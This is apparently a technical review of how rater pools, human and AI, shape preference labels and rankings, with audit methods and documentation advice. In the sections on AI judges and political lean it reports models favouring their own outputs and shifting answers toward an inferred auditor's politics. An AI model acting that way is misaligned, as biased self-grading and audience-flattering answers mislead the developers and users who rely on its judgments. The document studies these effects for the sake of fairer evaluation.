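|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Ties count as half a win, and the researchers calculated the differences before rounding. Part of each difference comes from other judges favoring their own families over the family in question. On average, judges gave their own family 55.1% of wins, about five points more than an even share.

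Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the most predictable answers.

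Awuni and colleagues report that when one judge belongs to the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differ from those of a panel balanced across the four families. Some of these differences may not be due to favoritism. An all-Gemma panel differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

Evidence that judges prefer their own answers is more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favored their own, nine disfavored them and three showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern when models graded answers about child safety. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote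 each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. A developer can't rely on hiding authorship to prevent self-preference and should check each judge for it.

### Whose views AI raters resemble

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how closely 23 versions of open models matched different human groups in judging whether texts were polite, intimate or offensive. For each text, the study compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings from each group. All the models matched college-educated raters best, and most matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to shifting about a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point rating scale. There was almost no gap between men and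 women.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a different result for education. Seven open reward models best matched the survey answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The study used different models and subjects, and its method may also have affected the result. Elle converted each model's scores into a distribution over the possible answers, so a model that scored every option similarly would best match groups whose members were evenly divided.

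Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, studied four small models, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of potentially harmful posts. Their method has four steps:

1. Calculate how unexpected each human rating is, given the model's predictions.
2. Summarize each rater by the quartiles of these scores.
3. Summarize the model in the same way, using only posts on which its label matched no human rater's. This summary is the "ghost annotator".
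4. Find the quarter of raters whose summaries are most similar to the ghost's, and count how many come from each group.

A group with no special resemblance to the model should have about 25% of its members in the closest quarter. When the researchers built the ghost from the same offensiveness dataset as the raters, the closest group was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania for Llama 3.1 8B, but men of the same age from the Indian cultural sphere for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Among men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, 27% were in the closest quarter for the 8B model and 13% for the 1B model.

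When Lai and colleagues built the ghosts from the other three datasets, young men from sub-Saharan Africa were still the least similar group, at about 21% to 22%, and women from Oceania the most similar, at 28% to 29%. The researchers attribute this to bias in the text all the models learned from. That is possible, but the first group had only 169 men, and chance alone could easily move its share from 25% to 21%. The repeated results also aren't independent, because they all use the same human raters. The method compares patterns of unexpected ratings, so a rater can be close to the ghost without agreeing with the model on particular posts.

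### Political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. New reward models trained on truthfulness data with the political content removed still favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

How far left a model appears depends on how it is tested. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire but most often sided with centrist parties when asked to vote on real referenda. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved well to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. The wording of the judging prompt could therefore affect a pool's political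 lean as much as the choice of models.

Choosing models with different political leanings may not produce politically varied verdicts. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from across the range of leanings it had observed: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the center. The judges agreed closely (0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and strongly penalized a right-leaning test answer. However, they were rating the political alignment of answers, and people of different parties might also agree on whether an answer leans right. It would be more worrying if the judges also agreed on which answer was better.

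### Personas and stereotypes

A developer might try to recreate a varied human pool by giving one model many personas. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by adding each group's traits to the prompt. In instruction-trained models, a Black persona moved the ratings further from those of real Black raters, especially on offensiveness. In base models, which have had no instruction training, personas improved the match for every group shown, but these models matched human raters less closely to begin with.

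The table shows average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The human column shows how far each group's average was from the average of all raters. The persona column shows how much instruction-trained models' ratings changed when they were given a persona.

| Group | Human raters | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
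| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The two columns have different starting points, so it is fairer to compare the gaps between groups. Black raters' average was 0.070 higher than White raters', while the gap between the corresponding personas was 0.106. Women and men gave nearly identical ratings, but their personas differed by 0.043. On politeness, Asian raters scored texts below average, while the Asian persona raised the models' scores.

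Partisan personas exaggerate group differences even more. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated Americans with real survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. If the total variation were the same, a 25-point gap between two equally large parties would grow to between 40 and 69 points. Simulated members of the same party also gave answers that were too similar. On one survey, the answers GPT-6.1 Sol generated for members of the same party had less than half the spread of the human answers.

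A developer who used such personas to test different mixes of Democrats and Republicans would therefore probably overestimate how much the mix matters. Adjusting the overall answers to match the survey didn't solve the problem, because opinions on unrelated subjects remained too strongly linked.

The details in a persona can greatly affect an AI rater's answers. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), personas with full partisan profiles were more hostile to the other party than real survey respondents. Removing the description of their feelings about the parties brought hostility down to the survey's level, and removing further details made the personas less divided than real people. A developer would have needed the human data to know which details to remove.

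### The case for AI raters

AI pools can avoid some problems of human pools because a developer can record exactly which model and prompt produced each label, have every judge assess every item, and rerun the whole set with one judge replaced. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments this way, with no gaps from dropout or uneven assignment. Repeating the work later requires access to the same model version, which is easiest to guarantee with open models.

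An AI rater can also estimate a group's opinion without role-playing a member. Amin and colleagues compared such estimates with the judgments of at least 50 members of each group on 120 comments. For women, one AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. That is useful when a developer can afford only a small panel for each item, but the standard is modest because the average of three to five yes-or-no judgments typically misses the true percentage by 22 to 29 points on a comment that divides women evenly.

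Adding more people keeps reducing that error, but running the same AI model more times reduced it only a little. Combining different models helped somewhat more, though the best single model often did better than the mixture. In a second dataset, AI estimates of what a group would say were generally less accurate for smaller racial groups, and they got worse as the researchers defined groups more narrowly. Turning on a model's reasoning mode could also make its estimates worse, apparently because the model applied a general definition of toxicity instead of estimating the group's view.

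An accurate estimate from AI raters can provide evidence of a community's views, but it doesn't give the people affected a say, which matters when a developer wants raters to have authority. A developer who wants evidence can combine human and AI raters. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) uses human labels to correct AI labels and collects more human labels from the groups for which the AI is least accurate. This gives those groups more of the work, and the researchers recommend paying them fairly.

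## How to test whether labels depend on the pool

A developer with AI raters can rerun a dataset with one judge replaced. With human raters, that would mean paying for every judgment again, so an audit mostly reuses the judgments already collected. It has seven steps:

1. State the target population and the range of group shares that would be defensible for it.
2. Keep every rater's judgments, with an identifier that follows the rater from item to item.
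3. Recompute each label at several group shares within that range.
4. Report the percentage of labels that stay the same at every share.
5. Drop each group in turn and recompute the labels.
6. Repeat the calculations on resampled sets of whole raters to see how much could be chance.
7. Retrain the model on a few altered pools and check whether its behavior changes.

Developers have to choose the range of shares to test before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick a range over which the labels happen to be stable. Census figures give some shares to within a percentage point or two. Others, such as the share of a chatbot's users who are conservative, may be uncertain by ten points or more.

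Rater identifiers are easy to get wrong, because columns called "rater 1", "rater 2" and "rater 3" may hold different people's judgments on different rows. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) withdrew a claim for this reason. Five different sets of raters had filled the three rater columns of IEMOCAP, a dataset of speech labeled for emotion, but an earlier version of the paper treated the columns as three fixed raters and reported large differences between them. On 3,917 utterances that the same three people had judged, knowing who gave which label made no clear difference.

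### Changing the group shares

Suppose the pool in the running example has 100 raters, 36 of them from Group A. Replacing a Group B rater with a Group A rater adds 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 expected approvals. Four replacements raise the expected total from 48 to 50, which is a tie and matches the 40% threshold found earlier. A fifth raises it to 50.5 and flips the expected majority label.

The developer can run this test without replacing any raters, by estimating each group's approval rate for an answer and calculating the whole pool's approval at each share. The table shows the results for the running example and four other hypothetical answers.

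| Approval in A and B | 20% from A | 36% from A | 50% from A | 80% from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% (running example) | Reject (40%) | Reject (48%) | Accept (55%) | Accept (70%) |
| 95% and 55% | Accept (63%) | Accept (69%) | Accept (75%) | Accept (87%) |
| 45% and 20% | Reject (25%) | Reject (29%) | Reject (33%) | Reject (40%) |
| 40% and 65% | Accept (60%) | Accept (56%) | Accept (53%) | Reject (45%) |
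| 53% and 48% | Reject (49%) | Reject (49.8%) | Accept (50.5%) | Accept (52%) |

Two of the five labels (40%) stay the same across the full range, but three (60%) do when the range is narrowed to between 36% and 50%. A percentage of stable labels therefore means little unless the developer also reports the range.

Almost anything could change the result of a vote as close as the one on the last answer, so it helps to count items with close votes separately from those on which the groups differ widely.

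### Dropping groups and resampling raters

Dropping a group shows how much the labels depend on it. Without Group A, approval of the answer in the running example falls to 30%, and without Group B it rises to 80%. Dropping a group that makes up 2% of the pool will rarely change a majority label, however strongly its members disagree with everyone else, so this step can't show whether the pool serves a small group well.

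Removing any raters changes some labels, so the developer should also remove random sets of raters of the same size for comparison. If removing 36 Group A raters changes 12% of labels and removing 36 random raters changes 9%, group membership accounts for only about three percentage points.

Resampling shows how much the results could vary by chance. The developer draws raters from the pool at random, allowing repeats, until the new pool is as large as the old one, then recomputes the results and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. Drawing separately within each group keeps the group shares fixed, so changes in composition don't add to the variation. Chance matters a good deal in a pool of 100. The answer in the running example would win a majority about 28% of the time with 36 raters from Group A and about 50% of the time with 41, so a single set of votes could easily hide the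 effect of replacing five raters.

Each draw has to include all of a rater's judgments. A strict rater is strict on every item, so 50 judgments from one person carry less information than 50 from different people. The formula for correlated AI judges also applies here. If 20 raters each make 50 judgments, and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.1, the 1,000 judgments carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Resampling single ratings ignores this correlation and makes the results look too certain.

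In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) compared resampling ratings within each item with resampling whole raters. They simulated a good model by drawing from real raters' answers and a worse one by randomly altering 30% of those answers, then tested for a significant difference between them. On a part of DICES in which every rater judged every conversation, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy when they resampled ratings, and 0.045 when they resampled raters. On a set of social media comments that raters had labeled in batches of 20, resampling raters raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference from 500 to 2,500. Part of that increase may come from resampling the batches as well as the raters. Between 500 and 2,500 ratings, they tested only 1,000.

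### Retraining on altered pools

Changing the labels doesn't always change the model trained on them. The changes may cancel out, as they did in Jha's ranking of six models, or affect too few comparisons to matter. To check, the developer can train one model on labels from the original pool, others on labels from pools reweighted to the two ends of the range, and one more for each large group, with that group left out.

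Several models trained on random pools of the same size should serve as controls. Every run should use the same candidate answers, the same number of comparisons and the same number of passes over the data. Sana and colleagues' comparison of a small panel with a large pool did not keep all of these equal. Raters from each group then compare the trained models' answers. If two models trained on random pools differ as much as two trained on different group mixes, the experiment has found no effect of composition.

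Few developers can afford dozens of training runs, but influence functions can help them choose which pools to try. These functions estimate how a trained model would change if some of its training data were missing. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect labelers' biases in the data used to train reward models.

### The fewest votes that change a ranking

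The steps so far change the pool in ways the developer has chosen. Another test is to find the smallest number of judgments, regardless of who gave them, whose removal would change the result. Checking every possible set is impractical. With 400 data points, there are over a billion ways to drop four, and at one second each, checking them all would take 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a shortcut, which they call the approximate maximum influence perturbation. They developed it for economics, where they found that a single household among 16,500 determined whether microcredit in Mexico appeared to raise or lower average profits. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, adapted the method to rankings of language models that rest on the Bradley–Terry model. To test whether the top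 model would lose its place, they proceed as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, and take the leader and the model with the closest score.
2. Give every vote a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the gap between the two scores would change if that vote's weight were slightly reduced. This approximates the effect of dropping the vote.
3. Sort the votes by this effect and drop the ones that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
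4. Fit the scores again without those votes. If the order has changed, the ranking is fragile. If not, try the next closest rival.

The same steps test the top five or top ten, using pairs with one model on each side of the cutoff. Checking about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

The last step is necessary because the approximation treats each vote's effect as constant, but the effect grows as votes are dropped. Suppose answer X beats answer Y in 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.20. Each vote for X initially contributes about 0.00018 to the gap, so the approximation predicts that reversing the gap would require dropping 1,104 of them, when dropping 1,001 is enough.

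Huang and colleagues ran the test on several public datasets, including votes by AI judges and, for comparison, basketball results. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. Experts (mostly graduate students) or an AI model judge the answers.

| Dataset | Judges | Drops needed to change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
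| NBA games | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

People's votes were more fragile than the AI judge's in Chatbot Arena but less fragile in MT-bench. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is less fragile than Chatbot Arena because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. The questions may well help, but expertise can't be the whole explanation, since the AI-judged version of MT-bench was also far less fragile than either Chatbot Arena dataset. MT-bench also ranks only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them.

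The two votes that decided first place in Chatbot Arena were both wins for much weaker models. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 released within months of each other (the paper contradicts itself on which one led). According to the paper's appendix, one of them lost to Vicuna-13B on a question about Python packages, even though Vicuna's answer broke off mid-sentence, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B on ideas for programming projects. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and it chose GPT-4's both times. A vote against a heavy favorite has an unusually large effect on the scores because the model fitted to the votes gave that outcome a low probability.

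### What the search can't show

The two votes were chosen from 57,477 because removing them affects the ranking most, so they don't represent a demographic group. Nobody knows whether the two voters had anything in common, and any real group casts votes on both sides. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top-ranked model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In all the other datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

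That 77% also shows how close the contest was, since randomly dropping 1% of the votes changed the leader almost a quarter of the time. After Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required dropping 38 votes. Removing the next three models as well raised the number to 63. A ranking based on basketball games, which have no raters, was nearly as fragile. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore good evidence that the top two models were practically tied, but very little evidence about who voted.

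A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove this fragility. Suppose 48% of 10,000 raters approve an answer. That is two points below half, or four standard errors, so the majority's disapproval is statistically significant. Yet dropping 401 of the raters who disapproved, about 4% of the pool, would reverse the result, and the share would be about the same with a million raters. Standard errors describe variation between random samples, while the search describes the worst case in one sample. Even when Huang and colleagues ranked the Chatbot Arena models by confidence intervals, dropping 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

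Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than discarding them. This is the concern with a skewed pool. Failing to find a set of votes whose removal changes the result is less informative than finding one, because several votes can have a large effect together even when none stands out alone. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) warns that methods that work well for a preset group of data points may do much worse at finding the most damaging group.

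### From single votes to raters and groups

The developer learns more about the effect of the pool's make-up if the search can only remove whole raters. To do this, they add up the estimated effects of each rater's votes, sort the raters by their totals, drop the most influential and refit. If removing three raters out of 1,000 changes the result, someone should look at how those three worked. For groups, the developer adds up the effects of all the members' votes. A Bradley–Terry ranking is quick enough to refit without each group, but with a reward model the estimates save a lot of time.

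*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such sums are reliable. The researchers removed sets of 0.25% to 25% of the training data from simple classifiers and compared the predicted effects with the effects of actually retraining. The predictions ranked the sets in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect. A developer can therefore use the predictions to choose which groups to test, but should retrain the model to measure the size of the effect. These classifiers were simpler than the neural networks behind reward models, and the paper shows that the pattern need not hold everywhere.

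One analysis of a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers found no correlation between a worker's influence and the number of examples that worker supplied. Counting labels is a good first check on a group's weight in pooled training, but it can miss an individual whose few judgments are unusual.

A group's total effect can hide opposing effects among its members. Suppose the older members of Group A push the reward gap up by 0.3 and the younger members push it down by 0.3. Dropping the group appears to change nothing, but a pool that recruited only its younger members would produce a quite different gap. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, propose dividing a group into clusters with similar effects and reporting each cluster's contribution. In their experiments with image classifiers, the usual estimate tended to be less accurate for groups whose members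 had more varied effects. A simple version for rater pools would be to publish the spread of the members' effects beside the total.

### Too few raters on each item

Three raters per item are too few to estimate a group's approval rate on that item. If 36% of the pool is from Group A, about 31% of three-person panels contain only one of the groups, and in the rest one group has only one rater. Measuring ordinary differences between groups takes much larger panels. The widest typical gap between groups in DICES was 13 points, and reducing the margin of error for the gap on one item to 13 points would take about 114 raters from each group.

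Having a large mixed panel judge every item is too expensive, but a developer can draw a few hundred items as a shared audit set and have the whole panel judge all of them. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, analysed data of this kind, a version of DICES in which 104 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. They suggest collecting such data early in a project and using the results to decide which groups the main pool needs.

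The audit items should be a random sample, or at least one in which every item had a known chance of selection. Otherwise the audit set has the same problem as a skewed pool. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* by sampling rejected answers in PRISM about twice as often as the rest. The estimates of user satisfaction were too low, and collecting more labels didn't reduce the error.

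The best way to divide a fixed budget between items and raters depends on the purpose. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same total cost. The first paper compared one rating per document with two, so the findings may not conflict. An audit of the pool's composition needs more raters per item because it has to estimate each group's judgments separately.

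A hierarchical model is the alternative when no shared set exists. It pulls each noisy estimate toward what is typical of the other items. Kawano and colleagues use one for types of task, with few labels for each, and the same formula works for the gap between two rater groups:

estimate = *g* · (gap observed on the item) + (1 − *g*) · (typical gap)

Here *g* is the variance of the true gaps across items, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the observed gap. Suppose all three Group A raters approve an item and only one of three Group B raters does. The observed gap is 67 points, but with so few raters its standard error is about 41 points. If gaps average 5 points across the dataset and have a standard deviation of 15, *g* is 0.12 and the estimate is about 12 points.

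That estimate is sensible for an ordinary item, but the model would give the same one for a question about abortion on which the groups are actually 67 points apart. The model can describe the whole dataset much better than it can identify the few items that divide people most, unless it also takes each item's topic into account.

### False alarms

An audit that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level will flag one of them on average even if none differs from the rest. Adding groups defined by several traits, such as young Hispanic men, multiplies the number of tests.

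Prabhakaran and colleagues use two methods to avoid mistaking chance differences between demographic groups for real ones. They first shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times to see what differences arise when group membership is unrelated to the judgments. Each rater's judgments stay together, so the test accounts for some raters being stricter than others. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results identified as significant.

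One analysis of the DICES data divided the agreement among each group's members by their agreement with everyone else. Across 20 groups defined by age, gender, ethnicity, or ethnicity and gender together, six of these ratios were significant before correction for multiple testing. The test counted the most extreme 5% in each direction as significant, so chance alone would produce about two. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correction. They agreed with each other 1.26 times as much as with others and judged conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, but the panel included only nine of them. In a larger dataset with about 4,300 raters from eight world regions, the ratios for three regions remained significant after correction.

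High agreement within a group doesn't necessarily mean that the group would change any labels. To measure that effect, a developer can keep the shuffling but replace the ratio with the percentage of labels that change as the group's share of the pool varies across the chosen range.

### Raters whose group is unknown

Some raters won't state their age or politics, and some developers never ask. Leaving these raters out assumes they judge like the others. It is safer to calculate the highest and lowest results possible across all ways of assigning the missing raters to groups.

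Suppose 100 raters judge the answer in the running example and 20 of them don't give their group.

| Group | Raters | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 |
| B | 50 | 15 |
| Unknown | 20 | 9 |

The developer wants each group to count for half. Weighted approval is 57% if all 20 belong to Group B and 48% if they all belong to Group A. Every other assignment gives a figure between these two, so the developer can't tell from the data whether the answer passes.

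Outside information can narrow the bounds. If the recruitment platform confirms that the pool includes 36 people from Group A, without identifying them, then six of the 20 must belong to it. Weighted approval must then lie between 52% and 56%, so the answer passes no matter which six they are.

Guessing each rater's group from other data is of limited help. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) derives bounds on the differences between groups when membership is known only through proxies. In a lending example, using location and income as proxies left a wide range of possible differences. Reporting that range is still more honest than reporting one exact figure that treats the guesses as facts.

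### When the same raters change

Labels can also shift while the pool's composition stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share *f* of judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their approval by δ, overall approval rises by *f* · δ. With their illustrative values of 20% and 15 points, the rise is 3 points, which would lift the answer in the running example from 48% to 51%, as much as replacing six Group B raters with Group A raters. An auditor comparing labels from before and during the stress could mistake its effect for a change in the pool's composition, or the reverse.

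The two leave different traces in the records. A change in composition shows up as a difference between people, while a change in state shows up within the same person's work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list signs that would support their hypothesis:

- a rater's judgments drift during a session
- many raters shift together when guidelines or policies change
- the drift grows after raters have seen many distressing prompts

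If raters' judgments stay stable once the auditor has accounted for topic, model version and guidelines, that would count against the idea that raters' state affects their labels. Showing raters some of the same items early and late in a session would be a direct test. This test works less well if one group does most of the distressing work, because the effects of state and group are then hard to separate.

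There is no direct evidence yet that this happens in preference labeling. Strain has been documented mainly in content moderation and safety labeling, and companies seldom release the records that would settle the question, such as time on task, breaks and earlier assignments. Outsiders can only examine finished models. Under the framework, an auditor sends each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and requests on the border of safety rules, and measures features such as how early the answer validates the user's feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that this test can't identify the cause, since a company may have made its model warm on purpose.

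### What the documentation should state

Most of these tests are impossible for outsiders unless the developer records the right things from the start. A dataset's documentation should state:

- **Purpose:** the target population, and whether raters were there to apply the developer's standards, to supply evidence or to decide.
- **Raters:** how many there were, where and when the developer recruited them, what they earned, and how many from each group passed each screening test or quit.
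- **Labels:** how many judgments each group supplied on each main topic, since headcounts can mislead.
- **Missing profiles:** which traits the developer asked about, and how many raters didn't answer.
- **Individual judgments:** whether the data include them, whether identifiers follow the same person across items, and which judgments the developer removed and why.
- **Aggregation:** the rule, the treatment of ties, the cutoff and any weights.
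- **Conditions:** how the developer assigned items to raters, every change in the guidelines with its date, and the length of sessions.
- **Audit results:** the range of group shares tested, the percentage of labels that stayed fixed, the same figure for randomly shuffled groups, and whether retrained models behaved differently.
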